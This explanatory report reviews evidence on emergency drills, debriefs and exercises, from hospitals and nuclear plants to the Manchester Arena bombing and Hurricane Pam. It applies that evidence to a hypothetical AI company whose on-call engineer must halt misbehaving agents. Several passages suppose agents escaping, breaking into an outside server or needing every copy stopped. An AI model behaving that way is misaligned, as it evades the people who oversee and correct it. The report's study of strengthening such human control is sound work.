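The Dutch trial also found that trained units used invasive treatment for severe bleeding about twice as often (odds ratio 2.2, interval 1.2 to 3.9). Trained teams may have recognised the danger sooner, or they may have treated women who would have recovered without it. Rehearsing a drastic action can make people more willing to take it, whether or not it is needed.

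### What debriefing adds

After an exercise, participants usually discuss what happened and what they would do differently. Researchers call this discussion a debrief or an after-action review. An organisation can hold one without writing an after-action report.

In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) pooled 46 samples with 2,136 people and found that debriefs improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a debrief does better than about 75% of people without one. In an invented example where on-call engineers take 20 minutes on average to stop a test job, with a standard deviation of six minutes, an effect of 0.67 would make them four minutes faster.

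The paper describes the benefit as an improvement of about 25%. This seems to refer to the move from the 50th to the 75th percentile, so it doesn't mean people work 25% faster or make 25% fewer mistakes.

Keiser and Arthur (2021) found a slightly larger average effect, 0.79, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, which covers 61 studies with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. By the same reasoning, the average person who had a review would do better than about 79% of those who didn't. This estimate is not independent of the earlier one, because the later analysis could draw on many of the same studies.

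Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found similar effects for medical and non-medical groups, and for individuals and teams. Debriefs worked better when they matched what the researchers measured, so a team that needs to coordinate better should discuss its coordination rather than each member's mistakes. A facilitator and a clear structure also seemed to help.

The average effect was about as large in real settings as in simulated ones, which is encouraging for the use of debriefs at work. But people in such studies typically repeat a similar task soon after the discussion. Keiser and Arthur likewise measured the results of training, and neither paper shows that a debrief improves the response to a different kind of emergency months later.

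Repeating a task helps even without a debrief, which is why these studies need control groups. Delbene and colleagues describe a disaster course in which teams went through a six-minute scenario, reviewed a video of their attempt with a facilitator, and then repeated the scenario. At least half the teams met 23 of the 34 objectives at the first attempt and 31 at the second. The debrief probably contributed to the improvement, but the teams also already knew the scenario the second time.

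### How quickly skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled studies of people who had learned a skill and then not used it. After more than a year, their performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person then did worse than about 92% of people had at the end of training. Performance fell faster on mental tasks than on physical ones.

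Performance can begin to decline within weeks of training. Delbene and colleagues include a study of 60 nursing students who learned disaster care either from case discussions or from a game that made them practise to a set standard of speed and accuracy. The case discussion group performed significantly worse after a month than after a week, while the game group did not decline significantly.

In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills*, Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned health workers to practise resuscitation on a mannequin every one, three, six or twelve months. After a year, 58% of those who practised monthly performed excellently, compared with 26% of those who practised every three months, 21% of those who practised every six months and 15% of those who practised once a year.

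An AI company can't simply copy the monthly schedule, because resuscitation is a precise physical skill and typing a halt command is not. But the engineer also has to remember which command applies, where the agents' credentials are and whom to tell, and she may forget these faster than she would a physical skill. If the company holds one exercise a year, she may face a real alert eleven months after she last thought about any of this. A few minutes of practice every month or quarter would suit such tasks better, and a written checklist would leave her less to remember.

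A written rule that the on-call engineer may stop any run doesn't fade in the same way, but the company has to tell new engineers about the rule and check that the rule still fits when it reorganises its teams.

### Predicting success inside a cyber exercise

Some exercises now take place on software that records everything participants do, so researchers can study performance without relying on anyone's opinion. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026) analysed 23 teams in the Czech Republic and Estonia, with 76 participants in total, mostly students. The teams played a company's incident response staff for about 90 minutes, investigating suspicious connections, blocking addresses and answering emails from imaginary colleagues. The software recorded which of up to 18 tasks they completed.

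The researchers trained a statistical model to predict whether a team would complete each task, using the activity logs and the text of the emails. They trained it on most of the teams and tested it on the rest. They measured its accuracy by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen completed task a higher score than a randomly chosen missed one. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The model reached 0.80 (interval 0.75 to 0.86) using both logs and text, and 0.73 using either alone.

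This result may be less impressive than it sounds, because the model predicted each task from the records since the team's previous one, and some of those records may have been made while the team was already doing the task. For example, it is easier to predict that a team will block an address if the log shows that the team has opened the blocking tool. A forecast made before the exercise, from the team's training or experience, would be more useful to a manager deciding whom to put on call.

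Borchers and colleagues also compared the level of thinking each task required, such as recalling a fact or judging an uncertain situation, with the level that appeared in the team's emails. Each step of mismatch reduced the odds of completing the task by about 35%. But the level of thinking and the mismatch together explained only about 4% of the variation in success. The researchers treated the absence of an email as the largest mismatch, although a simple task such as blocking an address didn't require an email.

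Success in this study always meant completing a task inside the exercise. *Assessment in Team Problem-Solving Exercises in Computing Education* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2026) tested automated scoring on the same teams, and that scoring has the same limit. Nobody observed these teams handling a real break-in or compared them with a group that had not rehearsed, so the results don't show whether the exercise made them better at their jobs.

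### What an AI team can take from this

In an AI incident, the tasks most like managing shoulder dystocia are those with a clear trigger and a known procedure, such as stopping a job, cancelling an agent's credentials or reaching the person on duty. For these, the evidence supports practising often, on the equipment staff use, and discussing each attempt before trying again. The benefit probably depends on how thoroughly the company trains, and a single day at an outside training centre is unlikely to help much.

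The inference is weaker for the first judgment, which is deciding what is happening. Midwives know what a stuck shoulder looks like, and it looks much the same every year. An engineer may have to decide whether strange network traffic is a fault, a legitimate test or an escape, and a new model may behave in ways the scenario's writers did not anticipate. Practice could even do harm if it taught the engineer to expect a repeat of last year's incident.

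These studies are also weak evidence for or against a company-wide tabletop, because they don't measure whether an organisation fixed its plan.

AI companies could produce better evidence. A company with a dozen on-call teams, whose agents set off alerts every week, could have the teams start rehearsals in random order, as the Scottish units did, and compare how they handle real alerts. The obstetric trials needed tens of thousands of births because serious harm is rare. A study of how long teams take to halt an agent could be much smaller, because every real halt provides a measurement. The company should also count unnecessary halts, in case trained teams become faster only by halting everything.

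## Timed and unannounced drills

A timed drill shows whether people did a task correctly and fast enough, which a tabletop exercise can't show. It doesn't show whether drilling improved their performance. For that we would need results from before and after a period of drills, or from similar organisations that didn't hold any. Drills are still useful because organisations can badly overestimate what they can currently do.

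### Actors in the emergency department

*Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) describes drills in which actors posed as patients in New York City emergency departments between December 2015 and May 2016. The city's health department invited 50 hospitals to take part, and 49 agreed. Some actors posed as patients with a fever, breathing trouble and a recent trip to the Middle East, which together suggest MERS, a dangerous respiratory virus. Others posed as patients who had been to Europe and wore theatrical make-up that looked like a measles rash. At most two employees at each hospital knew about the drill. An evaluator in the department recorded what the staff did and when.

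The staff passed if they masked and isolated the patient. They passed 74 of the 95 drills, and 19 of the 49 hospitals failed at least once. The median time from the patient's entry to masking was 1.5 minutes, and the slowest case took 47 minutes. The median time to isolation was 8.5 minutes, and the slowest case took 57 minutes. These medians leave out patients whom the staff never masked or never isolated. A company that reports its median time to halt the agents should therefore also report how often it failed to halt them.

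Because the staff thought the patient was real, the drills tested whether they recognised the danger as well as whether they knew the procedure. Asking about travel seems to have mattered most. Staff who asked passed 88% of the time (71 of 81 drills), and staff who didn't ask passed 21% of the time (3 of 14). The question may not explain the whole gap, since careful staff may be more likely both to ask and to isolate the patient, but staff who didn't ask lacked an important clue. According to several drill reports, staff were also unsure whether travel to Europe counted as a risk. A tabletop might have exposed that confusion too, but it would be less likely to reveal that only 36% of staff cleaned their hands, because few nurses would tell a facilitator that they planned to skip this.

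The city used the results to set two targets for later drills: one minute to mask a patient and ten minutes to isolate one. Half of the patients who got a mask had waited more than a minute for it, but the typical hospital had already isolated its patients in slightly less than ten minutes.

There is little sign that earlier drills had made the hospitals faster. In 2014 and 2015, New York had sent in actors posing as possible Ebola patients, and Foote and colleagues report a median time to isolation of nine minutes in those drills, about the same as in the later ones. This comparison is weak because Ebola was in the news and staff may have been unusually alert. Each hospital also had only about two drills in the later series, and nobody recorded how busy it was, so a hospital may have failed a drill only because it was unusually busy.

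### Test calls to health departments

The RAND tabletops described earlier had no agreed standard for scoring performance, but two of the same researchers later tested a task that did. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that a trained professional respond to any urgent report of disease within 30 minutes, at any hour. For *Improving and Enhancing Telephone-based Disease Surveillance Systems in Local Health Departments* (2007), Dausey, Chandra and colleagues had callers pose as doctors or nurses with an urgent case. The health department directors had agreed to this, but according to RAND's *Live Operators Crucial Factor for Public Health Department Disease-Reporting Hotlines* (2008), the researchers asked them not to alert their staff. The callers said it was a test as soon as they reached the right person.

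| | New York actors | RAND test calls |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 95 drills in 49 hospitals | 596 calls to 74 health departments |
| A pass | Patient masked and isolated | Trained professional reached within 30 minutes |
| Drills passed | 78% | About 75% |
| Organisations that passed every drill | 61% | 31% |
| Median time | 8.5 minutes to isolation | 8 minutes |
| Longest time | 57 minutes | 16 hours 43 minutes |

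The health departments look much less consistent than the hospitals, partly because each received five to ten calls and so had more chances to fail.

The median wait was eight minutes, but the average was 63 because a few calls took many hours. Even the average understates the problem, because it excludes calls that never reached a professional, which happened at least once in 28 of the 74 departments. For a doctor with a single urgent case, these long waits and failed calls matter as much as a department's typical response.

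Before the tests, 30 departments predicted that they would always respond within 30 minutes, but only nine did. In 68 departments, nearly all the staff whom the callers reached said there was a backup officer for urgent reports. In a tabletop, a manager could truthfully have described this backup, and the group would have moved on to the next inject without learning that some calls went unanswered.

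The odds of reaching a professional within 30 minutes were about five times higher when a person answered the phone than when a recording or pager did. A dedicated 24-hour line made no clear difference. Better-run departments may have been more likely to have operators, so hiring one might help less than the fivefold difference suggests. RAND notes that the CDC has since shortened its guideline to 15 minutes. Only about 13% of the departments had met that standard on every call.

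### A score for nuclear plants

American nuclear plants turn their drill results into a percentage, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, publishes the rules for calculating it. The details below come from NEI (2013), which a new revision replaced at the end of 2024, according to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*.

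The score covers three staff tasks that affect people living nearby: classifying how serious an emergency is, notifying the state and local authorities, and recommending whether the public should shelter or evacuate. Each time a scenario calls for one of these tasks counts as an opportunity. A general emergency, the most serious class, normally provides four: classifying it, notifying the authorities, deciding on a recommendation, and notifying them of that recommendation.

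An action succeeds only if it is timely and accurate. The staff have 15 minutes to classify the emergency once the plant's readings cross a set threshold, 15 minutes to make a recommendation once they have the data, and 15 minutes after each decision to begin notifying the authorities. The clock for classification starts when the reading is available, even if nobody has looked at it. Operators may not spend the 15 minutes trying to fix the plant to avoid declaring an emergency. To be accurate, the classification and recommendation must follow the approved plan, and the notification form must contain the right details, such as whether radioactive material is escaping.

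The score covers the previous eight quarters, or two years:

Score = 100 × (actions that were timely and accurate) ÷ (all opportunities)

A score of 90% or more is green, and the plant deals with its own mistakes under routine inspection. Below 90% is white, and the NRC watches the plant more closely. Below 70% is yellow, and the NRC gets involved in the corrective actions. In an example from NEI, a plant that succeeds at 75 of 84 opportunities scores 89.3%, which is white and one success short of green.

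All opportunities count equally, so the score hides important differences. If the staff fail to recognise an emergency, the plant loses one point, with no further penalty for the notifications that should have followed. It also loses one point for a serious mistake on a form. Savoia and colleagues argue that comparing organisations requires standard measures, while improving one requires details specific to it. The nuclear score is useful for comparisons, but a plant manager would need to know which nine actions failed and why.

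The NRC concedes that the method it used to set the 90% threshold lacked rigour. Its *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that staff reviewed inspection reports from 1994 to 1997, assumed that every exercise contained ten opportunities, and counted each one as a success unless an inspector had reported a problem. This gave 51 failures in 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of 96%. Staff then took the square root of the success rate, 9.7 points, as its standard deviation, subtracted this from 96% and rounded up to 90%.

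The square root of a success rate doesn't measure how much the rate varies. The NRC expects a typical plant to have about 120 opportunities in two years. If those opportunities were independent, the standard deviation would be about 1.7 percentage points, and a plant with the average record would almost never drop below 90% by chance. A plant that failed twice as often would also usually stay above 90%. Mistakes tend to cluster in bad drills, so actual scores vary more than this, but 90% is still a lenient threshold for detecting a plant that has got worse.

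### Whether a score invites easy drills

A plant can raise its score by holding more drills. If the plant in the example added a drill with 12 opportunities and succeeded at all of them, its score would rise to 87 out of 96, or 90.6%, and turn green. The NRC considered limiting the number of opportunities that count, but decided that it wanted a plant with a falling score to practice more. This makes sense if the extra drills are as hard as the others, but easier drills may raise the score without making the staff any better prepared.

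NRC staff also worried that a plant could coach one small team through several "dress rehearsals" and then score only the final performance. So they added a second indicator, the share of people in key emergency roles who have taken part in a drill or a real event in the previous two years. It is rated green at 80% or more. This makes it harder for a plant to rely on one small team, although under the 2013 rules people could also earn credit as coaches or evaluators.

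Plants largely assess their own drills, so the rules are meant to limit their discretion. A plant has to declare in advance which drills it will score, and can't remove a result because it was bad. If a member of the exercise staff prompts someone towards the right answer, that opportunity counts as a failure. If players have seen the scenario, the plant is expected to leave the affected opportunities out.

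Inspectors look for easy scenarios directly. Under the NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), they review the scenario for the large exercise that each plant holds every two years, and discuss it with the plant about 45 days beforehand. They check that it is credible, challenging and reasonably different from those in recent exercises. If the plant is reusing a whole scenario, they ask how it has kept the details from the players. The procedure allows 10 to 12 hours for this. It does not cover the many smaller drills and simulator sessions that can also count towards the score, where an easy scenario would be harder to notice.

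Real emergencies count too. NEI's *Counting of DEP Opportunities from an Actual Emergency* (2019) proposed excluding any emergency that a plant declares and later retracts because conditions had not justified it. NRC staff disagreed, calling real declarations a true test, and wanted plants to judge the decision by what was known at the time. An engineer who halts agents on a reasonable suspicion that turns out to be wrong deserves to be judged the same way.

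None of this shows that a plant with a high score would handle a real emergency well. The NRC found that drill results from 70 plants generally agreed with its own view of which plants were getting worse at emergency preparedness, but it had probably formed that view partly by watching exercises. The score also combines drills and real events in one percentage. If plants reported them separately, researchers could check whether plants that did well in drills also did well in real emergencies, at least the minor ones that happen often enough to compare.

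### Breaking software on purpose

Some large software companies test their response by causing real faults. Netflix wrote a program, Chaos Monkey, that shuts down the company's servers at random, so engineers have to build services that survive the loss. Google holds a multi-day disaster recovery test every year in which it disables live systems and keeps some experts and managers from helping. Kripa Krishnan, who ran the test, describes it in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012).

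One fault she reports was in the plan for communicating when normal channels fail. In the first exercise, hardly anyone found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than a hundred people found it, and Google discovered that the line could hold only 40. On a later call, someone put the line on hold, and everyone else had to listen to the hold music. Google could discover the 40-person limit only after more people were able to find the call, which is a good reason to repeat a test after a repair. This is also a rare documented case of people doing better at the same task in the next exercise, though it doesn't show how they would have done in a real disaster.

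These tests can cause the very outage they are meant to prevent, so engineers need a way to call them off and restore service.

### Preparedness as a probability

*The Problem of Measuring Emergency Preparedness* (2008), by Brian Jackson of RAND, provides a way to interpret all these results. Jackson treats preparedness as the probability that a response system will perform as planned when needed, and calls this response reliability. A list of trained staff, plans and equipment describes what an organisation could do if everything worked, so Jackson also wants planners to work out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much it would damage the response.

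The invented AI incident shows why this matters. The percentages below are made up, and each assumes that the earlier steps have worked.

| Step | Chance that it works |
|---|---|
| The monitor raises an alert | 95% |
| The alert wakes the engineer | 90% |
| She decides to stop the agents | 90% |
| Her login and permissions work | 95% |
| The command stops every copy | 95% |
| All five steps work | 69% |

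Each step usually works, but the whole response fails about three times in ten (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 is about 0.69). If the company adds a second engineer who also has a 90% chance of waking up, and the two fail independently, the chance that neither wakes is 1% and the whole response works 76% of the time. But if the paging service breaks down, it will wake neither engineer. Similarly, the health departments' backup officers could not have helped with a call that the phone system never passed on.

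Drills can replace these made-up percentages with measured ones, but it takes many drills. RAND stopped calling a department after five successes in a row because it judged that a sixth call was very unlikely to go differently. That was optimistic, since a department that responds in time to only 80% of calls would pass five in a row about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). To be 95% confident that a step works at least 95% of the time, a company would need 59 successes in a row.

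That is feasible for a step that is quick to test. A company that paged its on-call engineer once a week would have 59 results in just over a year. It could not hold 59 full-scale exercises, so it has to test the quick steps often and run the whole sequence occasionally to catch failures between steps. It should record how long each test took as well as whether it was passed. If an engineer halts a test job in four minutes in January and 14 minutes in December, she has met a 15-minute limit both times, even though something has gone wrong.

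## The Manchester Arena bombing: exercises that helped and a warning not acted on

Drills show how people respond when nobody is in danger, so to find out whether rehearsal carries over to a real emergency, researchers need one that follows soon after an exercise, which they can't arrange. The Manchester Arena bombing was such an emergency. At 22:31 on 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber attacked the arena's foyer as a crowd of 14,000 was leaving a concert. He killed 22 people and, by a police estimate in the report of the Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), physically injured another 237.

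Health staff in the city had practised for such an attack about eight weeks earlier, and many of them said afterwards that the exercise had helped. The police had taken part in a large exercise the year before, in which the officer in initial command had too much to do. Nobody fixed this problem, and it happened again on the night of the bombing.

### Elsa and Socrates

Exercise Elsa, on 22 March 2017, was a one-day tabletop for 108 healthcare responders, most of them commanders. The scenario involved two simultaneous incidents with about 400 casualties, including children and people with burns. The exercise was mainly meant to test a new plan for distributing casualties among the region's hospitals. The plan set in advance how many and what kinds of patients each hospital would receive, so that ambulance staff wouldn't have to call hospitals to ask which had room.

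Exercise Socrates, a functional exercise held a week later, simulated a suicide bombing and gun attack at Manchester Airport. It used the Emergo Train System, the whiteboard method described earlier, with 187 casualties. Ambulance staff sent the patients to hospitals according to the new plan and passed on their details in real time. Hospital staff sorted the patients and planned their care as they "arrived", which tested whether each hospital could cope with its share.

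### What the responders said

Skryabina and colleagues collected the 86 responses to their survey between August and December 2017. Seventy-nine came from Manchester responders and seven from responders to that year's attacks on Westminster Bridge and London Bridge. Thirty-six respondents had taken part in an exercise: 20 in Socrates only, five in Elsa only, eight in both, and three in an exercise in London. The researchers also interviewed 21 of the Manchester responders by telephone, including 13 who had attended Elsa, Socrates or both.

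The table gives half of the survey's 18 main comparisons. The ratings are averages, and higher is better.

| | Exercised (36 people) | Had not (50 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own training | 3.61 | 3.06 |
| Team's training | 3.36 | 3.16 |
| Organisation's training | 3.57 | 3.44 |
| Own performance | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| Organisation's command and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| Organisation's internal communication | 3.86 | 4.00 |
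| Organisation's external communication | 3.42 | 3.64 |
| Clear about own role | 92% | 90% |
| Clear about team's role | 89% | 92% |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. The other nine comparisons, which covered joint training, equipment, resources and dealing with questions from the public, showed no significant differences.

Luck probably doesn't explain the gap in personal training. Researchers who make 18 comparisons should expect about one to look significant by luck, but luck would produce a gap this large only about once in a thousand comparisons. But people who have just been trained are likely to think better of their training than people who haven't, whether or not it helped them.

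The survey also covered major incident plans. Staff who had taken part in the exercises were more likely than those who had missed them to say that the response had revealed limitations in the plans (86% against 64%) and that they understood how these would be addressed (89% against 62%). In each group, 79% said they had followed the plan. Of those who had missed the exercises, 46% had practised their plan in the previous three years, so the comparison may understate the benefit of rehearsal.

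Respondents gave Socrates, a functional exercise, much more credit than Elsa, a tabletop. Of the 28 who had attended Socrates, 24 (86%) said it had made a difference to their ability to respond, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who had attended Elsa. Most of the gap comes from people who attended only one exercise. Nineteen of the 20 who went only to Socrates said it had helped, compared with two of the five who went only to Elsa. The eight who attended both were less divided, with five crediting Socrates and three crediting Elsa. Elsa was mainly for commanders, while Socrates let hospital staff practise their own jobs, so the difference may have had as much to do with who attended as with the format.

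### What staff did differently

The interviews are more informative than the ratings, because staff described particular decisions.

The biggest concerned the distribution plan, which commanders used even though it was still a draft when the bomb went off. One interviewee said they wouldn't have done so without the confidence Socrates had given them. Another said ambulance control had saved time because the hospitals already knew how many patients to expect, and a third said knowing the type of casualty had given doctors and nurses "a bit of a heads-up".

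One emergency department also switched to a one-way system for moving patients, which had worked in the exercise. A clinician kept operating theatre space free for head injuries on the night, having learned to do so from the exercise, and believed that this saved lives.

The third change was to the blood supply. The exercises had exposed what one interviewee called "very basic, easy to fix niggles", and staff fixed them before May, so on the night they could concentrate on getting blood to patients. This is the only one of these examples in which every step is clear, from the exercise to a finding, a fix and changed behaviour. Only four interviewees talked about addressing lessons from the exercises, whereas 11 talked about the chance to practise.

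Skryabina and colleagues sometimes give the exercises too much credit. For example, they say the exercises supported a decision to keep injured parents and children together. But the interviewee who described this decision said it "had not even been considered beforehand", so staff may have improvised well.

One person who had to set up a hospital's control room panicked for a couple of minutes, then found an action card with a short list of the role's tasks and "fell into training mode". They wondered whether this would have happened if the bombing had come six months after the exercise. The study can't show whether it would have, because everyone who had attended Elsa or Socrates had done so about two months before the bombing.

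### How objective the evidence is

Skryabina and colleagues conclude that their study provides "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. The evidence doesn't seem objective, because all of it came from what staff said about themselves and their organisations about three to seven months after the bombing. The researchers didn't use hospital records to compare, for example, how quickly different departments got blood to their patients.

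The people who replied may not have been typical. Health organisations passed the survey link to their staff, and those who had found the exercises useful had more reason to open it. Only 13 of Elsa's 108 participants appear in the results. In the interviews, the researchers asked specifically about the role of exercises, which encourages interviewees to think of one. Three of the five authors also worked in the emergency response department of Public Health England, an agency that interviewees credited with helping to test the plan, although they weren't on the teams that ran the exercises.

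People can also be wrong about whether they followed a plan. North West Fire Control, which handles emergency calls for the fire service, told an official review that its operator had opened the action plan for a bomb. Its witnesses repeated this in statements to the Manchester Arena Inquiry. In August 2020, shortly before the inquiry began hearing oral evidence, the organisation established that nobody had opened the plan. The mistake had lasted more than three years, and the inquiry did not suggest that anyone had lied. The hospital staff who told researchers that their plan had run "like clockwork" may have been right, but nobody checked their accounts in the same way.

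The lack of a difference in self-rated performance doesn't show that the exercises failed either. The survey had so few respondents that it could easily have missed a real advantage of almost half a point, nearly as large as the gap in ratings of training. Guidance from colleagues who had taken part in exercises may also have narrowed the difference in performance.

The claim about the distribution plan has better support because it doesn't depend only on people who took part in the exercises. Sir John Saunders, who chaired the public inquiry, had legal powers to obtain evidence and no stake in Elsa or Socrates. He accepted that the draft plan had "worked well". Ambulance crews took casualties to the hospitals best equipped for their injuries, and staff were waiting for them. We can therefore be fairly confident that health services rehearsed the plan, used it and benefited from it. We are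 less certain whether they would have used it without Socrates, because the only evidence is what the interviewees said. Their claims that the changes saved lives are weaker still, because nobody has compared patients' survival with the likely survival under the old arrangements.

### Winchester Accord

Saunders was far more critical of what happened before patients reached hospital. Many of the problems began with the Force Duty Officer, the police inspector initially in command.

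In May 2016, Greater Manchester Police took part in Exercise Winchester Accord, in which mock suicide bombers and gunmen attacked the Trafford Centre, a shopping centre. According to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*, Saunders found that the Force Duty Officer was overwhelmed during the exercise, particularly in the early stages. He called it a "significant missed opportunity" to plan an adequate response to a similar attack.

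The other services noticed problems too. In Counter Terror Business' *Manchester terrorism training exercise 'quite a disaster'*, fire station manager Michael Lawlor describes major communication problems between the services. The fire and ambulance services had both expected a call from the Force Duty Officer or a firearms commander. Saunders suggested the phrase "quite a disaster" when he heard this evidence.

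The police received another warning in November 2016, six months before the bombing. *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry* (Ng, 2021) reports that the police inspectorate told an assistant chief constable that the force's plans for a terrorist attack relied too heavily on the Force Duty Officer.

### The night of the bombing

The Force Duty Officer on 22 May 2017 was Inspector Dale Sexton. He declared Operation Plato, the national response to an attack by terrorists moving through an area with weapons, but didn't tell the ambulance or fire services. Police Professional reports that he was also hard to reach by phone. Saunders concluded that Sexton "simply had too much to do".

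Sexton disagreed. He told the inquiry that he wasn't overwhelmed and had deliberately kept the declaration from the other services, because he feared they would keep key responders out of the foyer if they knew. If he was right, giving him an assistant might not have changed his decision. A more useful exercise would have made the three services discuss what each would do after a declaration, so that he had no reason to hide it. But the overload would still have mattered, because people who couldn't get through to him couldn't learn what the police at the scene already knew.

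Those police had quickly established that there were no gunmen in the foyer. Their commander thought it was safe enough for rescuers without special protection, and the Manchester Arena Inquiry found that he was right, but nobody asked for his assessment. Only one paramedic was in the foyer in the first 44 minutes, and only three went in to triage the injured. The fire service had suitable stretchers but wasn't there, so police officers, arena staff and members of the public carried people out on advertising boards, crowd barriers and tables. Saunders concluded that with a better emergency response, John Atkinson, one of the people who died, would probably have survived, and that there was a remote possibility that eight-year-old Saffie-Rose Roussos would have survived too.

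A shortage of ambulances, as well as the police commander's workload, hampered the response. Only seven of the ambulance service's 319 available vehicles could set off immediately, because the others were busy with patients elsewhere. An exercise could expose this shortage, but fixing it would still require paying for more ambulances.

### Why nobody fixed it

After the inquiry reported, Greater Manchester Police said that well-designed exercises could and should have identified its failings and led it to deal with them. An exercise had already identified the problem with the Force Duty Officer's workload, but it had not been fixed.

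Part of the reason may be that Winchester Accord also tested whether the Force Duty Officer could work from police headquarters instead of the usual control room. The police could have blamed any difficulties the officer had on the unfamiliar room.

Saunders gives more general reasons in the Manchester Arena Inquiry. Debriefs weren't as effective as they might have been, so the services sometimes failed to identify the changes they needed. When they identified shortcomings, they didn't always fix them. He had heard evidence that things had gone wrong in exercises in much the same way as they later did at the arena.

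The exercises also left out some of the people who needed them. Saunders recommended that the ambulance service include its non-specialist staff in joint exercises and that North West Fire Control take part in them, which suggests that neither had happened enough. He found that many of the non-specialist responders who went to the arena knew little or nothing about the plans for an attack. They would not have known what specialists learned in an exercise unless somebody taught them separately.

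In at least two of the emergency services, a single person's mistake could undermine the response, and there was no reliable second check. Almost all the senior commanders who gave evidence said it wasn't their job to ensure that their subordinates had done what they should, but Saunders thought it was. A senior officer taking up command could have gone through a list with Sexton, and asking "Have you told the ambulance service?" would have taken a few seconds. An AI company creates the same weakness if it expects one on-call engineer to halt the agents, brief the executives and answer the owner of a server the agents had broken into.

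The services also struggled to learn from the bombing itself. In July 2017, the mayor of Greater Manchester appointed Lord Kerslake to chair an independent review of the response. In March 2018, the chief constable wrote to Kerslake that the police could prove they had told the other services about Operation Plato within minutes, but they had not done so. The force corrected the letter on the next working day, and the chief constable later called it "a very grave error". Saunders was less worried that the letter might have misled Kerslake than that the force's leaders still didn't know such an important fact more than nine months after the attack.

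The police missed this failure even though staff filled in large numbers of debrief questionnaires. Saunders was struck by how little critical detail some of them contained. The criminal investigation, for good reason, didn't focus on the decisions of emergency commanders, and Sexton didn't make his first witness statement until December 2019, two and a half years after the bombing. If the police could miss a failure this serious when 22 people had died, it is less surprising that they didn't act on a failure exposed by an exercise.

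Saunders had the benefit of hindsight. A large exercise can produce dozens of findings, and after a disaster the one that mattered looks more obvious than it did at the time. We don't know how many other faults the police found in exercises and fixed, because a public inquiry has little reason to count them. But the inspectorate had raised this problem before the bombing, so the failure to fix it is only partly excusable.

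### How both accounts can be true

A study of the bombing by Skryabina and colleagues found that exercises improved the response, while a public inquiry found that the services had failed to learn from exercises. The study and the inquiry mostly looked at different people. The study surveyed health organisations, not the police or fire services, and 64 of its 86 respondents worked for hospital trusts and only five for ambulance services. Hospital staff could see that the patients who arrived were the ones they had prepared for, but most of the staff couldn't see what was happening in the foyer.

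A patient could be treated at a well-rehearsed hospital but wait a long time to get there. Lucy Jarvis, who was badly injured, told the Manchester Arena Inquiry that she waited on the floor of the station next to the arena for two hours before an ambulance took her. Hospital rehearsals could do little for her during that wait. Saunders praised the plan for distributing patients but said he was concerned about how long they took to get to hospital.

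The difference in format doesn't explain why one exercise led to improvements and the other didn't. Winchester Accord was large and realistic, and it clearly exposed the overload. A more realistic exercise would probably have exposed the same problem again.

Who had to fix the problem matters more. Hospital staff who found a problem with the blood supply could fix it themselves. The distribution plan needed agreement between many organisations, but they were already working on it, and Socrates gave them the evidence they needed to go ahead. To fix the Force Duty Officer's overload, the police would have had to redesign an existing job, perhaps with more staff, and agree with two other services on how they would communicate. Saunders also heard that cuts in public funding had hit big-city police forces especially hard.

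Socrates helped the hospitals partly because it was still fresh in staff's minds and its scenario happened to resemble the attack. Staff might have remembered less that was useful if the attack had come a year after the exercise, or if the incident had been a chemical leak. But a longer gap should have made it easier to fix problems found in an exercise. The hospitals fixed their blood supply in less than two months, while the police had a year to deal with the findings from Winchester Accord.

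At least some of the repairs were quick once people decided to make them. Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's list of improvements since 2017 includes a shared radio channel for the three services, introduced in May 2017, which their control rooms test three times a day. In June, the month after the bombing, the services got a dedicated phone line to the Force Duty Officer. In November, they used an unannounced exercise, Exercise Powerhouse, to test their initial response to a terrorist attack.

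Saunders recommended in 2022 that every police force set up a phone line, but this wouldn't have reduced the Force Duty Officer's workload. He also recommended that officers get special training before they take on that role and that someone else deal with the media during a major incident. He wanted the services to consider regular, realistic training that would give responders experience of the stress and pace of an attack that comes without warning. He also asked the government to ensure that national and local systems record the lessons of every joint exercise and that the services make the changes those lessons call for.

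## Hurricane and pandemic exercises later tested by real events

Governments have sometimes rehearsed a disaster months or years before a similar one struck. The gap gives officials time to fix the problems an exercise reveals, and an inquiry can later check minutes and emails to see whether they did. Exercises held before Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and Covid-19 in 2020 showed officials many of the problems they would face, and officials had fixed some of them by the time disaster struck.

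### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In September 1998, Hurricane Georges nearly hit New Orleans, and emergency planners realised how badly a direct hit would have gone. The area lies below sea level, so the levees that protect it would also trap floodwater. Louisiana asked FEMA to fund a response plan in August 2000, but serious work on it began only in 2004. *Hurricane Pam* (US Senate homeland security committee, 2006) lists several causes of the delay, including budget problems, the transfer of FEMA staff to homeland security and arguments over the scope of the work.

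In July 2004, more than 300 people from federal, state, local and volunteer agencies spent a week working through the response to an imaginary hurricane called Pam. In the scenario, the storm flooded New Orleans, killed 67,000 people and left at least 200,000 needing evacuation after it had passed. Planners normally write a plan and then test it with an exercise, but these planners had only six weeks, so they held the exercise first and used it to write the plan. Two weeks after the exercise, the contractor that ran it had a 120-page draft.

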